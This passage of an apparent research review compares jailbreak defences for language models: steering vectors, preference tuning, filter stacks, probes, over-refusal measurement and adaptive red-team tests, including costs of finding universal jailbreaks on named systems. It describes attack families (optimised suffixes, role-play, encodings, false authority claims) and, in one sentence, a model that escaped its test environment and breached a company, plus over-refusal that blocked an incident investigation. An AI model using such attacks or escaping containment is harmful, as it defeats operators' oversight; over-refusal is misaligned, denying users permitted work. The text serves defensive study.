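These experiments removed refusal rather than adding it, as a defence would, and none of them used DPO. They still support tuning first and computing the steering vector afterwards, as Thornton did. They also show that an operator has to retest the model's behaviour after any further training, because checking the weights for the edit is not enough.

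### Steering used to repair training

Steering can also restore refusal that later training has weakened. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, worked with versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. Their method, SPECTRA, takes the refusal direction r from the original chat model and writes it into the fine-tuned weights:

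W′ = W + α r rᵀΠW

Π keeps only the part of the output that is most active on harmful prompts. For an ordinary output h, the edit adds α(rᵀΠh) r. This is a form of gated steering stored in the weights, and it steers more strongly when the activation resembles those on harmful prompts. The table gives the ASR before and after the edit, in per cent. GPTFuzz generates variations on handwritten jailbreaks, and TAP uses a language model to search for effective rewordings of the request.

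| Fine-tuned model | Optimised suffix (GCG) | GPTFuzz | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 31 → 6 | 8.8 → 0 | 22 → 0 |
| Llama 2, law | 66 → 43 | 15 → 13 | 58 → 0 |
| Llama 2, finance | 62 → 47 | 7.8 → 7.8 | 28 → 0 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 36 → 0 | 68.6 → 7 | 36 → 0 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 66 → 1 | 64.7 → 0 | 8 → 10 |

The edit raised the over-refusal rate on ordinary Alpaca instructions by 0.2 percentage points on average, but Alpaca is an easy test. The same paper's comparison with other methods looks unfair to them. CAST supposedly added 62 points in that comparison, while Lee and colleagues measured an increase of at most about two points with their own settings on other models.

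One finding complicates the advice to compute the vector after training. Chhabra and colleagues tried a simpler edit, without Π, on the medical version of Llama 2. At the same layer, the original model's refusal direction cut the ASR of optimised suffixes from 31% to 4%, but the fine-tuned model's own direction cut it only to 25%. At the last token before the answer, the original direction responded much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones, while the fine-tuned model's direction barely distinguished them.

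This result comes from one model, and fine-tuning for medicine is quite different from preference tuning for safety. Still, the newest vector is not necessarily the best, so an operator who has both the original and the newer vector should test each. The same experiment also showed a small example of interference. The original direction helped greatly against suffixes but raised the ASR from 1.4% to 2.8% when the attacker manipulated token sampling. Subtracting the original direction from the newer one and adding the difference raised it to 8.0%.

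### Why moderate steering might raise attack success

Thornton's tuned model answered more requests, both harmful and harmless, at α = 1.0, but refused almost all requests at higher strengths. The work on the refusal direction suggests that the steering vector may point the wrong way, an explanation not among Thornton's three hypotheses.

Thornton's vector runs from attacks to safe prompts, while the refusal direction runs from harmless prompts to harmful ones. At α = 1.0, steering moves the average attack to the position of the average safe prompt, and a model normally answers safe prompts. Li and colleagues' regression predicts that a vector opposed to refusal will raise ASR and reduce false refusals, and Thornton observed both. *Steering Externalities* also describes harmful prompts moving towards the harmless region. Because Thornton computed the vector on the tuned model, steering would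 also cancel any extra separation that DPO had created between attacks and safe prompts.

Most of Thornton's attacks are jailbreaks, which already suppress the refusal signal, so the difference between them and safe prompts may mostly reflect style and wording. Ball and colleagues stopped jailbreaks by moving them towards plainly worded versions of the same harmful requests. Thornton moved them towards safe prompts instead, which could make them more likely to succeed.

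The main rival explanation is that any large disturbance can weaken refusal, whatever its direction. This is close to Thornton's idea that steering makes the model's decision unstable. Li and Kasneci's results with uncorrected vectors give the rival explanation some support. The table shows the change in ASR, in percentage points, averaged over their three traits.

| Model and attack | α = −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
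|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal suppression | −17.0 | −13.1 | −9.6 | +13.5 | +24.1 | +27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN | −17.1 | −11.5 | −4.3 | +7.6 | +16.2 | +19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal suppression | +13.2 | +6.8 | +1.9 | +6.0 | +26.5 | +36.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN | +23.6 | +12.7 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +14.3 | +29.9 |

On Qwen, steering helped or harmed depending on the sign of α, as expected if the vector's direction matters. On Llama, these attacks worked better whichever sign α had, which looks more like damage from the disturbance itself. *Steering Externalities* also cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random vectors broke refusal. However, random vectors stopped some of the jailbreaks in Ball and colleagues' tests, so disturbance does not always favour the attacker.

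Thornton's other two hypotheses, that steering damages or competes with what DPO taught, have the least direct support. The trait, compliance and JSON vectors all made models less safe without any extra DPO. Those models had already had safety training, so steering clearly can interfere with trained refusal, but these results can be explained without a special conflict with the DPO stage that Thornton added. Glass and colleagues' experiments concern refusal that returns during later training, so they do not help to choose between the explanations. SPECTRA shows only that steering along a suitable direction can support trained refusal.

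Three inexpensive measurements on Thornton's released files would separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Cosine of the vector with Mistral's refusal direction | Untuned model at α = 1.0 | Tuned model at α = −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vector points away from refusal | Clearly negative | ASR rises | ASR falls |
| Any disturbance this large weakens refusal | Could be near zero | ASR rises | ASR rises |
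| Steering conflicts with the added DPO | No clear prediction | Little change, or ASR falls | No clear prediction |

The test on the untuned model, which the ablation lacked, matters most. A random vector of the same length would be a useful further control, since it should raise the ASR only if the disturbance explanation is correct.

None of the explanations accounts for the fall in ASR at α = 2.0 and above. A vector that points away from refusal should keep making the model more compliant as its strength increases, and in the table above the harm on Llama was still growing at 1.5. Stronger steering may have produced broken text, which Thornton did not check for. Li and colleagues had their judge classify incomprehensible answers separately, and these made up less than 5% of answers in nearly all their runs. Rejudging Thornton's answers the same way would show how many of the apparent refusals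 at high strengths were real.

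## Comparisons of combined defences and their cost in refused harmless requests

A combination of defences can block more attacks just by making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless. In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 single defences and 15 combinations to try to separate this effect from a real improvement in telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

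### Refusing more and discriminating better

The researchers asked a model to state, with a single digit, whether it would comply with a request or refuse it. The probability of the "refuse" digit gives each request a refusal probability p. Two measures then compare the defended model with the undefended one:

mean shift = (average p with the defence) − (average p without it)

distance change = D(with the defence) − D(without it)

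They calculated the mean shift separately for harmful and harmless requests. D measures how much the two groups' distributions of p differ. One such measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and largest when they do not overlap.

A defence produces a safety shift if it raises p for both harmful and harmless requests, whether or not the gap between them widens. It produces harmfulness discrimination if it increases D, by raising p for harmful requests or lowering it for harmless ones. Suppose p averages 0.3 on harmful requests and 0.1 on harmless ones. A defence that changes these averages to 0.6 and 0.4 produces a safety shift, while one that changes them to 0.5 and 0.05 improves discrimination.

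On LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older open model that takes images as well as text, safety reminders and fine-tuning mostly produced safety shifts. Rewriting the query improved discrimination, and random changes to the text or image had little effect. Long and colleagues saw the same pattern in three newer vision-language models and in the text-only Llama-3.1-8B.

The refusal probability only roughly predicts what a model does when it answers. Across the defences, block rates in this yes-or-no task had a rank correlation of 0.59 with block rates in ordinary use.

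On this scheme, a fixed steering vector is a safety shift almost by definition, because it pushes every prompt towards refusal. Canonicalisation and gated or input-dependent steering, such as Dang and colleagues' method, are meant for discrimination. Preference tuning could do either, depending on the training pairs.

### Tests on LLaVA-1.5

Long and colleagues then measured real answers on two test sets. The first was MM-SafetyBench, which moves the harmful words of a request from the text into the image, and to which they added 450 harmless requests. The second was drawn from MOSSBench and had 196 plainly harmful requests and 240 harmless ones that look harmful. For the 7B model, the table gives the percentage of harmful requests blocked and the percentage of harmless requests answered.

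| Defence | MM-SafetyBench: blocked | MM-SafetyBench: answered | MOSSBench: blocked | MOSSBench: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 98 | 14 | 97 |
| Safety demonstrations | 15 | 97 | 37 | 95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20 | 95 | 50 | 88 |
| Demonstrations + fine-tuning | 60 | 90 | 65 | 77 |
| Stating the query's intention | 7 | 98 | 20 | 99 |
| Safety reminder | 12 | 96 | 32 | 96 |
| Intention + reminder | 36 | 97 | 51 | 86 |
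| DPO | 6 | 97 | 28 | 97 |

The demonstrations are six sample exchanges in the system prompt, three of which end in a refusal. In the intention method, the model first states what the user is trying to achieve, then uses that statement as a hint when it answers.

Both combinations blocked far more of the MM-SafetyBench attacks than multiplication predicts. Demonstrations and fine-tuning together blocked 60%, compared with a predicted 28%, and intention and reminder together blocked 36%, compared with a predicted 13%. On MOSSBench, the first pair blocked about as much as predicted and the second pair somewhat more.

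Combining defences also led to more refusals of harmless requests than their separate rates would suggest. On MOSSBench, the refusal rate for harmless requests was 5% with demonstrations alone, 12% with fine-tuning alone and 23% with both. If the two defences acted as separate filters, the combined rate would be at most 17%. The rate was 1% with the intention method alone, 4% with the reminder alone and 14% with both. Alotaibi and Ahmed saw the same effect in their stack of seven safeguards.

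Long and colleagues recommend pairing a safety shift with a discrimination method when an operator wants to balance blocking attacks against answering harmless requests. The MM-SafetyBench results support this, but on MOSSBench fine-tuning alone performed almost the same as the recommended pair, blocking 50% of attacks and answering 88% of harmless requests. On the 13B model, the reminder alone blocked 47% and answered 92%, and adding the intention method made little difference, with 49% blocked and 90% answered.

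Pattern matching may have inflated some of the gains, because the reminder tells the model to say "I am sorry", one of the phrases that the researchers counted as refusals. The undefended model may have declined some of the same requests in words that the researchers did not count.

The same problem could have hidden part of DPO's effect. The DPO training pairs came from SPA-VL, a dataset whose answers often discuss the danger instead of refusing. Long and colleagues did not test DPO together with any other defence, so their experiment does not show what preference tuning adds to a combination.

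Supervised fine-tuning on VLGuard, a dataset of mostly refusals, blocked every MM-SafetyBench attack but left the model answering 9% of harmless requests. Adding 5,000 general examples to the training data raised the share of harmless requests answered to 43%, and the model still blocked 97% of attacks.

### Steering vectors refined by preference optimisation

*Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines two of the three techniques in SPO-VLM, a method for vision-language models. The method uses preferences to improve the steering vector and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it does not test whether steering works well on a preference-tuned model.

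The first stage computes a mean-difference vector from each of three datasets of toxic or harmful prompts and adds them with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The second stage adjusts the resulting vector v by reinforcement learning. Each training example has a wanted answer r⁺ and an unwanted answer r⁻, and the method compares how much the vector changes the probability of each:

π(r⁺ | h + v) / π(r⁺ | h) − π(r⁻ | h + v) / π(r⁻ | h)

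This resembles the DPO margin, with the unsteered model as the reference. The reward has one term for low toxicity and another meant to keep the model's descriptions of the image accurate. As printed, the second term rewards a mismatch between image and caption, which is probably a sign error.

An ablation on Qwen2-VL-7B shows what each stage added. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Toxicity score | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, Anthropic's harmful prompts |
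|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 75.0 | 55.2 |
| First stage | 21.0 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| Both stages | 11.5 | 6.4 | 4.5 |

Most of the protection against jailbreaks came from the ordinary steering vector. Preference optimisation mainly lowered toxicity, which its reward measured directly. The first-stage vectors came from the same datasets as these tests, so attack success rates (ASRs) may be higher on other attacks. On MM-SafetyBench, which supplied no training data, SPO-VLM still had a lower ASR than both the undefended model and ASTRA, an earlier steering method.

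Refining the vector seems to have reduced its side effects. On MM-Vet, a test of image understanding, MiniGPT-4's score fell from 32.6 to 17.7 with ASTRA but only to 31.1 with SPO-VLM. LLaVA-1.5-13B's score still fell by almost a third, from 28.6 to 20.2.

Wu and colleagues did not test over-refusal, a serious gap for a vector trained to suppress harmful answers. *FineSteer* (2026) tested BiPO, which also learns a fixed steering vector from preference pairs, and found that it blocked jailbreaks very well but wrongly rejected general queries.

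### Preference tuning against steering

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared DPO with three steering methods, using the same training data for all four. The table gives their results as percentages, averaged over Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. AIM is a handwritten role-play jailbreak.

| Defence | ASR, AIM | ASR, refusal suppression | Over-refusal, XSTest |
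|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 28.8 | 20.5 |
| DPO | 2.7 | 1.7 | 27.7 |
| Mean-difference steering | 40.7 | 29.1 | 21.7 |
| Probe-based steering | 40.9 | 28.9 | 20.3 |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8 | 19.8 | 28.1 |

DPO was by far the strongest defence here, whereas in Thornton's ablation DPO contributed little and steering provided most of the protection. The data may explain part of the difference. Guan and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF, and Kumar and colleagues found that most of the preferred answers in one version of that dataset were unsafe. A steering vector computed from such pairs would hardly point towards refusal. Guan and colleagues found that DPO improved steadily with more data, while steering benefited more from better data. With small, carefully chosen datasets, flow-based steering sometimes matched or beat DPO.

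Further training on harmless instructions weakened DPO's protection, raising its ASR to 43.6% on AIM and 14.9% on refusal suppression. It also lowered the over-refusal rate to 17.5%, so the model became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests.

Guan and colleagues repaired much of this damage with a probe that reads the model's activations and blocks answers it classifies as harmful. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe cut the average ASR of the retrained DPO model from 50.0% to 4.2% and slightly increased over-refusal. This is good evidence for combining preference tuning with a defence that reads activations. But the probe only blocks answers, so the result does not show that steering the same model would help.

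Preference tuning can itself make models refuse more harmless requests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* describes training three base models with ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 6.0% to 34.4% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.4% to 31.6% on Gemma-2-9B and from 17.2% to 32.0% on Qwen3-8B. Supervised fine-tuning led to over-refusal rates of 36.0% to 62.4% and higher attack success rates than ORPO on all three models.

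Fine-tuning on written reasoning about whether each request was safe gave a different balance between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests. On Gemma, over-refusal was only 0.8%, but the ASR on WildJailbreak, a large set of disguised requests, was 38.6%, against 3.4% with ORPO.

### Stacks of filters on newer models

The largest comparison of combinations, by Luo and Han, left out preference tuning and steering but included newer commercial models. They used older models to select three stacks of defences, then tested those stacks on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. Each cell gives the result for GPT, then for Gemini, in per cent. Answer quality is measured with AlpacaEval, in which a model judge compares answers to ordinary instructions.

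| Stack | Reduction in ASR | Change in answer quality | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input filters, safety reminder, three output filters | 100.0 / 96.3 | +1.4 / −0.5 | 7.6 / 8.0 |
| Two input filters, two output filters | 92.3 / 96.1 | −1.9 / −2.5 | 8.0 / 7.2 |
| Two input filters | 90.4 / 84.8 | −6.3 / −10.1 | 1.2 / 1.2 |

Without a defence, neither model refused any of the harmless XSTest prompts. The smallest stack refused the fewest of them but lost the most answer quality, so a low refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones does not guarantee that ordinary users get good answers. The stacks also use different input filters, which makes it hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the number of layers.

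More defence layers do not always help. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards as working pipelines, and no pair had a lower attack success rate than its stronger member had alone. Adding the second safeguard would therefore increase computation and false refusals without improving protection against that attack. Their full stack of seven safeguards refused 398 of 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench, while the undefended model refused 16% of them.

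Decoding a request before a filter reads it can also increase over-refusal. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to transcribe images and restate encoded requests in plain words. Running the filter both before and after decoding lowered the ASR, but it raised over-refusal in all ten combinations of filter and model. When an attack counted as successful if any of eleven disguises worked, no setting in their main comparison brought the ASR to 40% or less while keeping over-refusal below 70%.

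Adding a defence of a different kind lowered the attack success rate further, but Zhang and colleagues tested this with only one filter and one model. The combined defences still refused far too many harmless requests for practical use. Their decoder was a language model working largely on images, so exact rules for Unicode text may lead to fewer such refusals.

### What over-refusal tests measure

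XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, written by hand, and 200 harmful ones for comparison. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), XSTest's creators found that models often refused because they reacted to particular words. OR-Bench has 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes OR-Bench's harder subset, which strong models still tend to refuse, and a set of toxic prompts used to identify models that answer everything.

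The rules for counting a refusal also differ. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sorts responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a refusal only if two judges from different model families agree, which lowers the rate whenever they disagree.

That paper tested six models on prompts from ten public test sets and found that the classic over-refusal sets are nearly saturated, so they barely distinguish the models. These sets can still show how many more harmless requests a model refuses after a defence is added, as in Luo and Han's tests, where the refusal rate was zero before the addition.

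These rates do not apply to ordinary traffic, because the test designers chose prompts that models are likely to misjudge. Alotaibi and Ahmed set a probe on Vicuna's activations to block 1% of ordinary instructions, but on JailbreakBench's harmless requests the probe raised the refusal rate from 8% to 26%. TRYLOCK's over-refusal rate of 48% likewise applies to requests that resemble attacks.

To estimate the rate on real traffic, an operator needs to know the share s of harmless requests that resemble the test set:

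false refusal rate = s × (rate on look-alikes) + (1 − s) × (rate on other harmless requests)

Suppose a combined defence refuses 8% of look-alikes (harmless requests that resemble harmful ones) and 0.1% of other harmless requests. If look-alikes make up 1% of harmless traffic, the defence refuses about 0.18% of harmless requests overall. At a security company where half of the harmless requests are look-alikes, it refuses about 4%. Users whose work involves dangerous subjects can therefore face a high refusal rate even when the average is low.

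### When attacks are rare

Even a small false refusal rate affects many people if most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them attacks. An additional defence cuts the attack success rate from 10% to 5% and refuses another 0.5% of harmless requests. It stops 50 more attacks and refuses about 5,000 more harmless requests, or 100 for every additional attack stopped.

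| Attacks per million requests | Extra false refusals | Attacks stopped | False refusals per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,950 | 500 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5 | 1,000 |

The same defence can therefore be a good choice for a service under heavy attack and a poor choice for one that is not. This is hard to see in results from test sets, which often contain about as many attacks as harmless requests, or more.

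The trade-off is worse when attackers persist. Suppose the 1,000 attacks come from 100 people who each make ten independent attempts. The defence reduces the number who succeed at least once from about 65 to 40, so it stops 25 people while refusing nearly 5,000 harmless requests.

Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a successful attack does. If H is the average harm that an answered attack adds and c is the average cost of a false refusal, the extra defence is worthwhile when:

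H / c > [(1 − q) × rise in false refusal rate] / [q × fall in ASR]

q is the share of requests that are attacks. In the first example, a successful attack has to be at least 100 times as bad as a false refusal. That is plausible for working instructions for a serious crime but doubtful for a rude poem. H counts only the harm the answer adds, so it is small if the attacker could easily find the same information elsewhere.

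### Security work and the gravest domains

False refusals can also do serious harm. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that security teams lose time when a model refuses to analyse malware or explain an exploit, while attackers can choose models with fewer restrictions. Bianco writes for Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of a company that sells security products, and so has an interest in the question.

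The main example is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model. Bianco says this delayed the response, but doesn't give the length of the delay or any measured refusal rates. The case shows that c can be large for some users, but not how often this happens.

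The argument for accepting more false refusals is strongest where one successful attack could kill many people. Suppose one request in a million is a serious attempt to build a weapon capable of this. With the same change in rates as before, the defence turns away 100,000 harmless requests for every attack it stops. If each successful attack would add a 1% chance of a thousand deaths, stopping one prevents ten expected deaths, or one for every 10,000 harmless requests refused. Many people would accept that trade-off, especially since a refused user can often rephrase the question or ask elsewhere.

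Bianco's point about unrestricted models weakens this argument only where those models would help the attacker as much. The argument also supports strict defences only for the most serious subjects. When a steering vector or preference dataset raises refusal on every sensitive topic, most of the harmless requests it causes the model to refuse are on subjects where a successful attack would do far less damage.

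An operator could allow looser settings for security teams and others with a legitimate need, but shouldn't grant them on the basis of a claim of authority in the prompt, because an attacker can make the same claim. Such claims may also lead to more refusals for honest users. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that invoking legal authority increased refusals, and cites a similar result for explicit authorisation in cybersecurity. An operator would do better to verify these users separately and change the settings on their accounts.

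## Evidence from adaptive tests and deployed systems

A fixed set of attacks tests whether a defence stops existing prompts. Developers who know those prompts can train on them or write rules against them, which lowers the ASR on the set even if new attacks work as well as before. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, note that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. FAR.AI, a nonprofit headed by Gleave that tests safeguards, reports in its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), that it found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. It worked with the developers to reduce them, so repeating the same attacks afterwards would mostly test the repairs.

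Attacks built for a particular defence can succeed much more often than earlier tests indicated. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) reached an attack success rate of up to 53% against an activation-based defence for which the reported rate had been 0% in some settings. McKenzie and colleagues reached 71% against a pipeline of filters that had completely stopped a strong existing attack on the same requests.

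The first result matters for gated steering because a gate such as CAST's relies on the same kind of measurement. Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that checks activations at several model layers and token positions. Their best attack on it, which used full knowledge of the defence, succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. Designers may miss the worst weakness in their own defence, but their own attack is still better evidence than a low ASR on old prompts.

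### What a sound adaptive test needs

The tester has to state what the attacker knows. McKenzie and colleagues ask whether the attacker can inspect each component's weights or see only its verdicts. They also ask whether the attacker can query the components separately, can tell only which one blocked a request, or sees only the final outcome. TRYLOCK's trained components are public, so a fair test of TRYLOCK would let the attacker use all of them.

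Tests should also specify how much effort the attacker can use, because most systems can be broken with enough of it. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every frontier system it tested. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours, an improvement that a pass-or-fail test would not have shown. Tests should also specify the number of attempts allowed per request, since even a small chance of success on each attempt adds up.

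The test must also include harmless requests. Before comparing pipelines, McKenzie and colleagues adjusted each one to refuse 15% of a set of harmless requests. They call that rate impractically high for most uses, so their test favoured the defender, but their attack still worked.

Thornton's ablation included harmless requests but no adaptive attacker, so TRYLOCK's final ASR of 5.6% is only a lower bound.

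### What developers deploy

Developers of the leading closed models train them to refuse and then add classifiers as a further defence. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from FAR.AI, credits the strongest current safeguards to more than a year of work on such layered systems. It cites Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 4, deployed in May 2025, and OpenAI's layered defences for ChatGPT Agent, deployed that July. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's approach as a lightweight filter that looks for dangerous topics and calls a more compute-intensive classifier only when necessary.

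*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's own system, whose classifiers were trained on synthetic examples generated with the guidance of a written set of rules, the constitution. One classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, this system refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased computation by 23%.

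Their successor evaluates each answer together with its prompt, because attackers had found exchanges in which the prompt and the answer each looked harmless alone. In some of these exchanges, the model disguised its answer, which canonicalising the input cannot prevent.

The new system starts with a probe that computes a score at every token:

z = w · h + b

Here h is the activations of all the model layers joined into one long vector, and training sets w and b. The system averages the scores of neighbouring tokens, so a single odd token does not stop an answer. If the average passes a threshold, a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, reads the exchange. The final score combines the two:

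final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe needs very little extra compute because the model has already computed h. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. In a month of live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier.

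The table compares this system with three earlier designs that the same team tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
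| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest result. If the design in the first row adds about as much computation as the original system did (23%), the new one adds less than 1%.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the original system's 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one. Still, 0.05% of ordinary traffic is at most 500 false refusals per million requests, and fewer if some of the refused requests were real attacks. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did,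 so chemists and biologists probably get a higher rate of false refusals than other users.

The evidence on robustness comes from people who earned bounties for breaking the system. In an estimated 1,736 hours, none found a universal jailbreak, defined as a single strategy that gets the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The test was adaptive because attackers could change their approach after every refusal. But one vulnerability is too few to rank this design reliably against the older one. At the older design's rate, 198,000 independent attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

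Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the design in the third row, but expert testers outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The best probe alone left an ASR of about 1.4% on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, whose verdicts were more strongly correlated with each other. This agrees with Yang's finding that adding a different kind of filter helps more than adding another of the same kind. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which makes all the combinations look somewhat better than they are.

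### Reading activations and writing to them

A probe and a steering vector can use the same direction in the residual stream, but they do different things with it:

reading: block or escalate if w · h + b > τ

writing: h′ = h + αv

A probe reads the activation h without changing it, so it works like any other filter. If the probe's score stays below the threshold τ, the user gets the same answer the model would have given without the probe. Steering modifies h and so changes the model's computation, which is why it can make answers worse or weaken trained refusal.

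This difference also makes a probe easier to introduce safely. Anthropic measured the 0.05% rate in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live requests without acting on the scores. An operator can use such data to set the threshold before the probe blocks any requests. To test steering this way, the operator would have to generate a second, steered answer to each request and judge both answers.

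Gated steering already checks each request, so an operator could simply block the ones the gate flags. One reason to steer instead is that the gate may be too inaccurate to block attacks on its own. TRYLOCK's classifier, for example, stopped far fewer attacks as a filter than when it set the steering strength, because with steering the system also acted on prompts labelled safe or suspicious. Steering would add less protection if the detector were more accurate.

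Steering does not appear as a defence against jailbreaks in any of these accounts of deployed safeguards. McKenzie and colleagues write that no major developer is publicly known to have adopted defences that modify the model's own behaviour, such as circuit breakers. They suggest over-refusal and complicated implementation as possible reasons. Steering would count as such a defence, although they do not discuss it. Some developers may use it privately, but there is no public evidence from production systems that it works.

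### What it costs to break four deployed systems

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested four leading closed systems through their developers' interfaces. They collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, including role-play, false claims of authority and encodings. They made 1,000 random combinations of these, and an experienced tester assembled 500 more. The harmful requests covered cyberattacks and four kinds of weapons: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive.

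Each combination was first tested on eight requests in an area. Those that succeeded on at least half were tested on 24 new requests, and those that succeeded on at least half of these were tested on all 72. The researchers called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72, which differs from Anthropic's definition.

| System | Universal jailbreaks, random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
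|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they depend on how they are calculated. The averages divide spending by the number of jailbreaks found. A second estimate gives the cost for an attacker who screens combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works. In the four areas where the random search found a universal jailbreak, this estimate ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts Grok's cost for cyberattacks at only $24, compared with $206 under the second estimate. The ranking of the systems is more stable, with Grok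 cheapest to break and Gemini next under every setting the researchers tried.

The random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four weaker systems. The expert combinations produced none on Grok 4.5 either, although they had produced ten on Grok 4.3. The announcement's claim that the attacks on Grok worked in every area is therefore wrong by the report's definition.

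The automated judges probably undercounted successes. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, they missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes. But judging errors are unlikely to explain the zeros, because the researchers also checked 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, older versions of the two strong systems, and found no successful jailbreaks.

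A more serious limit is that the leaderboard is not an adaptive test. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that use a system's replies to improve the next attempt, because running them against so many requests would cost too much. They wrote new versions of known attacks instead of copying public prompts, which makes the test harder to pass than an ordinary fixed set. All the requests were harmful, so the ranking does not show how often each system refuses harmless ones. It also does not show which part of a developer's stack stopped an attack.

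The report's Minimal Standard lists attacks that a system should withstand and leaves the choice of defences to the developer. In separate recommendations, Timm and colleagues advise developers to:

- monitor the model's private reasoning;
- run probes on its activations;
- filter prompts and answers independently;
- train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's;
- test combinations of jailbreaks.

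Two of the three techniques in TRYLOCK resemble recommendations on this list. The list includes training, though with a different emphasis, and filters that can decode common encodings such as Base64 and ROT13. This supports decoding text before it reaches a classifier, but not necessarily before it reaches the model. The recommendations use activations only for monitoring, not steering.

FAR.AI promised updates as new models come out, but no later round appears to have followed by early December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has newer figures for the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, it was 1.4% on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon.

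Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores refusals of harmful requests together with answers to harmless requests of the same type. It tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open models without safety classifiers. A difference between an open and a closed model on this index may therefore come from the classifiers rather than the model.

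### What attackers typed

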